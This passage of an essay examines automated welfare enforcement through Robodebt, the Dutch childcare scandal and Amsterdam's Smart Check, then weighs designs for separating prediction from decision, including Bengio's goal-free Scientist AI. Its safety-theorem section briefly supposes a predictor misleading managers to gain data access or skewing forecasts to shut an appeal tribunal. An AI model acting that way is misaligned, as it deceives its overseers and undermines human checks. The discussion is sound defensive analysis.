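The department's staff devised the replacement, which became known as Robodebt. The Cabinet approved it in 2015 as the main part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with about 14 times as many reviews per year as officers had done before. A letter told each person to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the person didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. As in Michigan, this could make it look as if people had been earning money while they claimed benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight.

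The department then demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund. Robodebt went from sensing to enforcement with only a crude estimate of fortnightly income in between. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

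Instead of a compliance officer making enquiries, recipients had to prove the department wrong. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the department's 2015 pilots, so it had reason to expect that many wouldn't respond. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase.

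Several people outside the process could have stopped it. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, with considerable input from the department's staff, and reported that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

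Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were a better, independent check. They set aside a number of debts because averaged income could not prove that anyone had been overpaid, but they reviewed only the cases of people who appealed. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The government relied on averages alone until November 2019, almost three years after newspapers began reporting false debts. It stopped after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt.

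In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). By the Commission's figures, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against it in 2024, after the Commission revealed new evidence.

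On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The headnote to the judgment, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is about A$3,800 each. Payments to people who chose a fixed sum were due to begin in October 2026, but those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

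Prediction had little to do with Robodebt's failure. The Royal Commission described the automation as "extremely rigid" business rules, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt did less predicting than the process it replaced, which had used the likelihood of overpayment to choose which files to open. Most of the blame belongs to the people who wanted the savings, and the Commission was dismayed by how far public servants had gone to oblige their ministers. Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging had helped prompt an outside legal opinion in 2018. The opinion agreed with him, but the department left it in draft.

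### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Prediction played a larger part in the Netherlands. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, through the benefits arm of its tax authority. This one organisation paid the allowance, chose which parents to check, decided whether they had been entitled to the money, demanded it back and collected the debt. It also handled the first stage of any objection.

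From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, which it judged discriminatory and unlawful. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

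The tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, rather than the model, explains why a check could ruin a family. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share of the costs might have to repay the entire €10,000. If officials also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they would refuse her an affordable payment plan. A perfect model would have found more parents with a real gap in their paperwork, and officials would have treated them just as harshly under the same rule.

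The authority also suspected whole groups without using any score. In 2014 it stopped payments to around 300 families who used the same childminding agency, before examining their individual cases. An official committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, concluded in 2019 that the authority had shown "institutional bias" in dealing with them. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's lawyers, had written in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

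Parents in the Netherlands could appeal to independent courts, so the final decision was formally separate from the investigation. But for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the same all-or-nothing reading of the law as the tax authority, so appeals repeated that mistake instead of correcting it. Australia's tribunal recognized the department's mistake but couldn't make the department stop.

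In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) puts the number of wrongly accused families at 20,000, but the Netherlands has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised them at least €30,000 each.

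The model helped determine, in a discriminatory way, which parents came under suspicion. How much those parents stood to lose depended on how officials and judges read the law. A separate body that looked at each family's circumstances could have limited the damage from both the model and that reading of the law.

### Officials who can refuse

Lawyers inside both governments saw what was wrong, and their superiors ignored them. A combined system might have nobody in that position. Their absence would matter even if the system were accurate, because a leader who needs many people's cooperation has to persuade them, and some may refuse.

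The legal scholar Jon Michaels argues that a government agency contains its own version of the three branches of government. Its politically appointed leaders act as the executive. Its career officials, whom leaders cannot easily dismiss, provide the independence of a judiciary. The public and interest groups debate and challenge the agency's plans, somewhat as a legislature would. On this view, an agency can legitimately combine these powers as long as the three groups check one another. Michaels was worried about privatisation, which moves work from protected officials to contractors.

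*Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers* extends the worry to automation. Suppose a new minister wants the benefits office to treat every claimant who has recently moved house as a suspect. Today the minister would need hundreds of caseworkers to carry out the order, and some would object, delay or tell a journalist. If software handled the claims, one engineer could do it by changing a setting. The essay also predicts that the remaining officials will become more compliant, because they know a machine could replace them, and that the public will find it harder to challenge rules that exist only in code.

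In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, applies this argument to the US presidency. He observes that no president has ever really controlled the executive branch, because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. AI could change that, because a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo in every agency against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president has never considered. Rozenshtein suggests that the friction many reformers want to remove from the bureaucracy may help protect the country from tyranny.

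Rozenshtein also warns of perfect enforcement. The US has thousands of criminal laws and millions of regulations, too many to enforce in full, so police, prosecutors and agencies choose their cases. That leaves room for mercy and common sense. He imagines a president ordering a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts action against them. The president might claim a duty to do this, since the Constitution requires presidents to take care that the laws are faithfully executed and a shortage of staff would no longer be an excuse. Full enforcement would also make existing laws much harsher without a vote, as with the $1,000 fine that most offenders used to escape.

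Most of the scenarios in Rozenshtein's lecture are hypothetical. "Perfect" also refers only to how many offenders the system reaches, and it may reach people who aren't offenders too. If it checked 50 million people who were in the country lawfully and made a mistake about one in a thousand, it would wrongly start action against 50,000 of them, faster than an overworked immigration office could.

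However, Australia's experience counts against relying too much on officials. Civil servants invented Robodebt, and senior ones defended it for years after they had good reason to think it unlawful. Officials can also obstruct a leader who is right. If voters elect a government to make benefits more generous, caseworkers who disapprove of claimants can slow the change. Ulysses S. Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. If officials instead quietly spare the people they sympathise with, a bad law can survive for decades and still be enforced against everyone else.

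### The case for combining the roles

Discretion is often unfair. Engstrom points to US disability judges, some of whom grant 10% of claims while others grant 90%. If their caseloads are similar, judges at these two extremes would disagree about at least 80% of applicants, whose income would then depend on which judge they got. Software can at least apply one standard to everyone. Rozenshtein concedes this, and thinks automated enforcement might satisfy the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process better than millions of fallible officials do.

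Automation can also take power away from an agency's leaders. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, imagine legislatures writing a learning algorithm into law. To build one, someone has to specify what it should achieve and how much each kind of error counts, which could bring those choices into public debate. Officials who are lazy, or too close to the industry they regulate, would have less room to depart from what the legislature wanted. *Robo-Bureaucrat* assumes that agency leaders control the software, and its conclusion changes if only a legislature can alter it. Cuéllar and Huq also warn that the legislature would depend on the engineers, and that a self-updating algorithm could extend the influence of politicians whom voters removed long ago.

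The economic argument goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and cannot all reach the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data and process far more of it than a person could. Central coordination would then become easier. Ten offices need 90 lines of communication if each sends its plans to all the others, but only ten if each deals only with a headquarters.

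They model a headquarters and two local managers. In the simplest version, with no local knowledge to lose, central ownership is certain to be better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs everything together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could achieve alone. If α is a fifth, centralising is sure to be better once λ exceeds 1.6. But if managers know things they can't pass on, they should keep control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make such knowledge rarer.

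In Robodebt, the government treated the second situation as if it were the first. Each person's fortnightly earnings were local knowledge, held by employers and on old payslips, and the annual figure in the central database did not show them. If employers reported earnings to the tax office every payday, a central system could calculate many overpayments correctly without asking anyone. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model measures only economic output, so it leaves out the danger of abuse. They do warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation.

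Engstrom thinks critics of automated government ask for too much. He expects a success story for every horror story, and notes that many of the famous scandals, including Michigan's, involved simple hard-coded rules that anyone could have read. The Social Security Administration uses more advanced software to give judges' draft decisions a second check for errors. He also warns that every new procedural safeguard slows down agencies that are already too cautious, and that wealthy companies use such safeguards more readily than poor people do. Courts have never reviewed most decisions about whom to investigate, so the secrecy that critics blame on algorithms is often a deliberate feature of the law.

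His point about scandals is right, and both Robodebt and the Dutch case support it. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a better model would not have given Australia's tribunal the power to stop the scheme or led the Dutch courts to read the law differently. His warning about delay is stronger, since a second check takes time that an office could spend paying claims.

Properly checking every flag would take the benefits office about 2,200 hours a year. If those checks were independent and went wrong only 5% of the time, they would spare 4,655 honest households. That is about 29 minutes of an official's time for each household spared.

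## Ways to divide the roles

A government can separate the roles in its software or in the organisation that uses it. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed the most ambitious software design, which is to build very capable AI systems that predict events without pursuing any particular outcome.

### A predictor with no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act. Developers can make a system less dangerous by reducing any of the three, for example by keeping its knowledge narrow, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. The paper proposes Scientist AI, an intelligent system without goals that would explain observations and estimate probabilities. It could help with research, or check an AI agent by estimating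 the chance that each of the agent's planned actions would cause harm.

Today's language models learn largely by imitating human text, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes training Scientist AI on data that separates facts from claims. If an official wrote "claimant hid income" in a file, the data would record that the official wrote it, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claimant hid income. This distinction could have helped Michigan's unemployment agency, which recorded its own false accusations as fraud.

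The developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. They also could not choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy in use. A ministry that kept the more accurate of two rent models would break this rule, because a model can become more accurate by harming tenants. They could add new observations to the training data for a later version, so a benefits office would still need random audits to keep its own wrongful decisions from distorting that data.

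Some forecasts affect the outcome. In the bank run example, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that forecast accurate. The predictor would estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. A separate program, the scaffold, would then choose one using a rule that people had written and could inspect. If the rule were to prefer the announcement least likely to cause harm, for example, the scaffold would announce 10%.

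The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the answer. If the chance is 2% with the answer and 1% without, releasing it would double the chance of harm, so a guardrail that allowed an increase of at most 50% would withhold it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this rule assumes withholding an answer is safe. In a benefits office, withholding the assessment of an urgent claim could leave a family without food. Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the increases compounded, the odds would rise to 2.7 times their original level even if no single answer came near the limit. The office would need a limit on the combined risk from all the answers as well as on the risk from each one.

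### The safety theorem

The 2026 paper also proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the designers allow. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with the same level of error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If at most one in a million untrained predictors at any given level of error were dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones up to 100 times as common, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000.

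The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that both numbers are small is hard because nobody can calculate either one directly. To show that the first is small, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many errors that all fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. The share could be far larger if one flaw could cause all the errors at once. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

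For the second number, they argue that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects, so they could become more common only by accident. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it. Testers could show that the first number is too high by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't show that it is low.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, or the safety of an AI agent built around the predictor. These exclusions matter more for the benefits office than the theorem does. A single error is enough to flag an honest household, so an honest predictor with incomplete records could produce all 4,900 of the office's false flags.

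### When someone always acts on the prediction

Suppose the office connects such a predictor to its payment system and adds a rule to stop every claim with a fraud score above 67%. The predictor still has no goal, but the rule gives the combined system one, and the connection to payments lets it act. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor as part of an agentic system. Little would change if the office replaced the payment software with officials who always follow the score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself could then count as the decision.

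If the theorem's assumptions hold, the design would still make the predictor very unlikely to mislead managers to gain access to more data, or to distort its forecasts so that the office closes the appeal tribunal. But it wouldn't stop a minister from lowering the threshold to 23%, and the predictor's reputation for honesty might help the minister defend wider powers.

The office could use the guardrail to check individual decisions, for example by estimating how likely each stopped payment is to leave an honest family without rent money. But the same predictor would produce both this estimate and the fraud score, so an error in the payroll records could make it overestimate the chance of fraud and underestimate the chance of harming an honest family. How the office divides the work determines whether anyone else looks for such mistakes.

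### Advice only

In the most familiar division, the system scores claims and officials decide what to do about the flagged ones. No household loses money until a person has had a chance to catch a mistaken flag. In the earlier example, this division required 2,200 hours of checking a year and, with independent checks, led to 180 more missed frauds.

This arrangement fails if officials approve even a small share of flags without reading the files. On the earlier figures, carefully checking every flag gains 11,300 units a year, while stopping every flagged payment loses 80,000. If officials sign a random one in eight files unread, the losses cancel the benefit of their careful checks on the rest. An office that divides the roles this way therefore has to give officials enough time to read each file, and information that the model doesn't have.

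### Automatic grants and human refusals

The office could instead let software approve claims but never refuse them. It would pay the 93,300 unflagged claims immediately and send the rest to officials. A software error could then cost the public money, but could not by itself permanently deny an honest household its benefit.

The office would pay the 200 fraudulent claims that the model misses. To look for them by hand, officials would have to read every unflagged file. At 20 minutes per file, this would take 31,100 hours, or the work of about 18 full-time officials. At the error rates in the earlier comparison, they would find 120 of the fraudulent claims and suspect about 9,300 honest people. Automatic approval seems clearly better here, although dishonest claimants might gradually learn what an unflagged claim looks like.

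Delay is a more serious problem. If an automatic approval takes a minute and a human decision takes three months, a flag amounts to a three-month refusal. The office would need to set a deadline for officials and pay the claim provisionally if they miss it. It would also have to decide who bears the cost of a mistaken approval. The Dutch childcare system paid parents in advance and ruined many of them by demanding the money back. A family that gave correct information shouldn't have to repay money because the office's software made a mistake.

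This division also works only if there is enough money for everyone who qualifies. When a relief agency has 3,000 food parcels for 10,000 households, software that chooses the 3,000 recipients also refuses the other 7,000.

### Automatic steps that the office can undo

Another option is to let the system take easily reversible steps on its own, such as sending letters and pausing payments. An official would have to approve the rest, such as a permanent stop, a debt or a penalty. The office could then act quickly on a suspicion without imposing its harshest measures automatically.

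However, the office can undo a payment decision more easily than its consequences. A household with savings may hardly notice a week's delay, while another may miss the rent. The office could allow pauses only for households that have said they can manage, or limit them to part of the payment. It also has to decide what happens when officials fall behind.

Suppose each pause lasts a week. The 6,700 flags come to about 129 a week, but officials have time to check only 100. If payments restart automatically unless an official objects, about 29 households a week have theirs restored without a check, and about 400 frauds a year continue. If the pause continues until someone reads the file, about 1,500 households will be waiting by the end of the year, about 1,100 of them honest. The choice of default therefore determines whether the office or the claimants bear the losses caused by the staff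 shortage.

An automatic restart works only if the system can't renew its own pauses. The office could enforce the time limit in the payment software, which the fraud system couldn't change. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version, in which each AI agent is registered to a legally responsible person and software checks the agent's actions against its legal authority as it acts. They argue that controls written only by the organisation using an agent may limit what it can access but don't settle what authority it has. The scheme still needs testing in practice.

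### Separate operators

The office could also have one organisation score claims, another decide them and a third hear appeals. No single organisation could then choose the threshold, apply it and judge the complaints. Disagreements between the organisations would leave a record that outsiders could examine.

Using three organisations costs more because each needs staff and access to the evidence. Claimants may also wait while files move between them. No organisation may end up responsible for a decision, as nearly happened with SCHUFA and the bank. If all three rely on the same payroll records, they may repeat the same mistake. If the office hired two competing companies to score claims under Hudson's zero-sum rule, neither company should also run the payments or collect the debts, because the rule fails when a predictor can affect claimants directly.

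An appeals body can correct an error that affects many people only if it sees enough cases and has power over cases other than the appellant's. Australia's tribunal lacked that power during Robodebt. Suppose the office stops all 6,700 flagged payments and nobody appeals against 4,250 of the stops, 2,450 of which affect honest households. If the appeals body reviewed a random 400 of the unappealed stops, at 20 minutes each, it would need about 133 hours and would find around 230 wrongful stops. A law could then let it suspend automatic stops until the office fixed the problem. This would help people who never appeal and take much less time than hearing every case.

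### A line between mechanism and policy

In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, Ford (2020) borrows a design principle from computer science. Programmers often separate mechanisms, which are tools that people can use in many ways, from the policies that determine how to use them. Ford accepts AI in mechanisms, such as a sensor that measures a car's speed, but wants people to decide whether the driver deserves suspicion.

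Ford says that AI has no legitimate role in defining, implementing or enforcing policy. This is much stricter than a similar division people sometimes describe, in which officials make the rules and AI carries them out. He rejects even recommendations from AI, because an official who can blame the machine has little reason to question it. Under his division, AI at the benefits office could read a scanned payslip or match two spellings of a name, but it couldn't suggest whom to investigate.

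Ford's reasons go beyond accuracy. He thinks people should live under rules they can understand and contest, but under a model trained on past decisions they would be subject to patterns from old cases instead. He also thinks officials who share a bias may one day notice it and object, and that an agency may lose that chance by building the bias into software.

But at the benefits office, his division would mean catching fewer frauds and investigating more honest people. If investigators had to rely on officials' own suspicions, which are right about 11% of the time, opening 6,700 files would uncover about 730 frauds and put about 5,970 honest people under investigation. With the model's ranking, opening the same number of files uncovers 1,800 frauds and affects 4,900 honest people. Ford would reply that agencies come to give up their judgment because of numbers like these. That may be a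 good reason to refuse automatic penalties, but it is a weaker reason to reject the ranking, since more innocent people would then be investigated.

The line is also hard to draw. In Robodebt, spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year determined who owed money, even though it looks like a neutral calculation. The looser division, in which people make policy and software carries it out, would have allowed Robodebt, because officials chose the policy and software applied it using fixed rules. An office that adopts either version would need to test its "mechanisms" for choices that change what people receive.

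### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried an advice-only division with unusual care. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications and identify those that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

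The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could follow. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official checked whether a flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third from another department made the decision. Staff had training and instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much.

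The city's data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved when the city consulted them, but a council that included benefit recipients did not. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Other benefit recipients may share their distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition to it.

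Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that, in its first test, the model wrongly flagged about 18% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 14% of those with it. The city wanted these shares to be equal, so that both groups bore the same burden of needless investigations. By another measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because 40% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% of the flags on others. The caseworkers were also biased, but they tended to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

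The city then changed how much each past case counted in training to reduce the bias against people with non-Western nationalities. This nearly equalised wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. In the city's internal tests, the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned in a different direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. With so few applications, some of these differences may have been due to chance. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators found problems about as often as before.

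Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

Amsterdam stopped the project in November 2023, although the staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimates that it had spent about €535,000. Because it divided the work between employees, a bad flag could lead to an unnecessary investigation but not, by itself, to a refusal. Dividing the work couldn't make the flags accurate, but testing with real applications showed that the model was failing before the city made it permanent, so Amsterdam avoided years of mistakes like Michigan's.

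The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a system would still make mistakes, but they would usually be unnecessary offers of help.

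### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act restricts some predictions according to the evidence behind them. It bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It has no exception for accurate predictions. A benefits office that compared claims with wage records would face less legal risk than one that scored people on their backgrounds.

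The Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override its results and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. They will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and credit assessment among the other uses affected. In the meantime, the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions still protect claimants.

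In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum telling US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on a person's rights or safety. A score can therefore be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way to appeal, and were to stop using systems that didn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it doesn't directly govern a state that uses its own software to check food-aid claims.

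The United Kingdom has moved towards allowing automated decisions and correcting them afterwards. Its version of the GDPR used to prohibit most significant decisions made without a person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, permits many more. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which many disability claims contain. Under the Act, a decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a routine signature isn't enough to avoid the rules.

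These safeguards work only if people use them. In the imaginary benefits office, the 2,450 honest households that never object would lose their money even though each had a right to human review. The UK approach would suit granting benefits automatically much better than stopping them automatically.

Australia's reforms after Robodebt partly address the secrecy that let the scheme continue. In October 2024, a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced one whose decisions against income averaging had not been published. The new tribunal must publish decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, which would make it harder for a department to keep losing the same argument without the public knowing. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or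 substantially helps to make, but this rule doesn't require a person to check those decisions. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024.

### Delegating to a system that knows more

Legislatures and courts already supervise agencies that have more expertise than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on US administrative law for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the point at which a company must test a model for dangerous abilities. But a minister in charge of a fraud system faces the same difficulties, because the system may have information she can't evaluate and may pursue something other than what she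 intended.

When Congress gives an agency power, it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and it has to delegate power over questions of major importance explicitly. A legislature that applied these requirements to the benefits office would have to say how much wrongly stopping a payment matters, not just tell the system to reduce fraud. If it wanted the software to stop payments, it would have to expressly allow that. Under such rules, ministers would have had to put a method like Robodebt's income averaging before parliament, where someone might have asked whether it was lawful.

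Courts can also check how an agency made a decision when they can't judge the technical details. They ask whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than a justification found afterwards. A benefits office could meet a similar requirement by saving the data, model version and rule behind each decision. Caputo hopes that studying the inner workings of AI models and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually give people more insight into AI models than they have into human agencies. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about their own design, and accept that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words. A model's stated reason may not be what produced the result, so an official should check it against the evidence.

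US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. Caputo wants AI systems that take part in governance to take public views into account too, partly because people affected by a rule often know things that those who wrote it don't. The public's influence can still be limited. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients changed the model's inputs, but the city went ahead with a pilot that the council had asked it to abandon. A legislature could go further and require an elected body to approve such a system before an agency uses it on real claims. In Amsterdam, officials told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

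Caputo suggests that an AI system could do the technical work of setting a threshold, while an accountable person might still accept or reject the result. At the benefits office, the system could estimate how many frauds and honest households each threshold would affect, and the minister could choose one. She would need to see several options and the drawbacks of each. If she received only one recommended number, she would be approving it much as the Ming emperors approved their secretaries' drafts.
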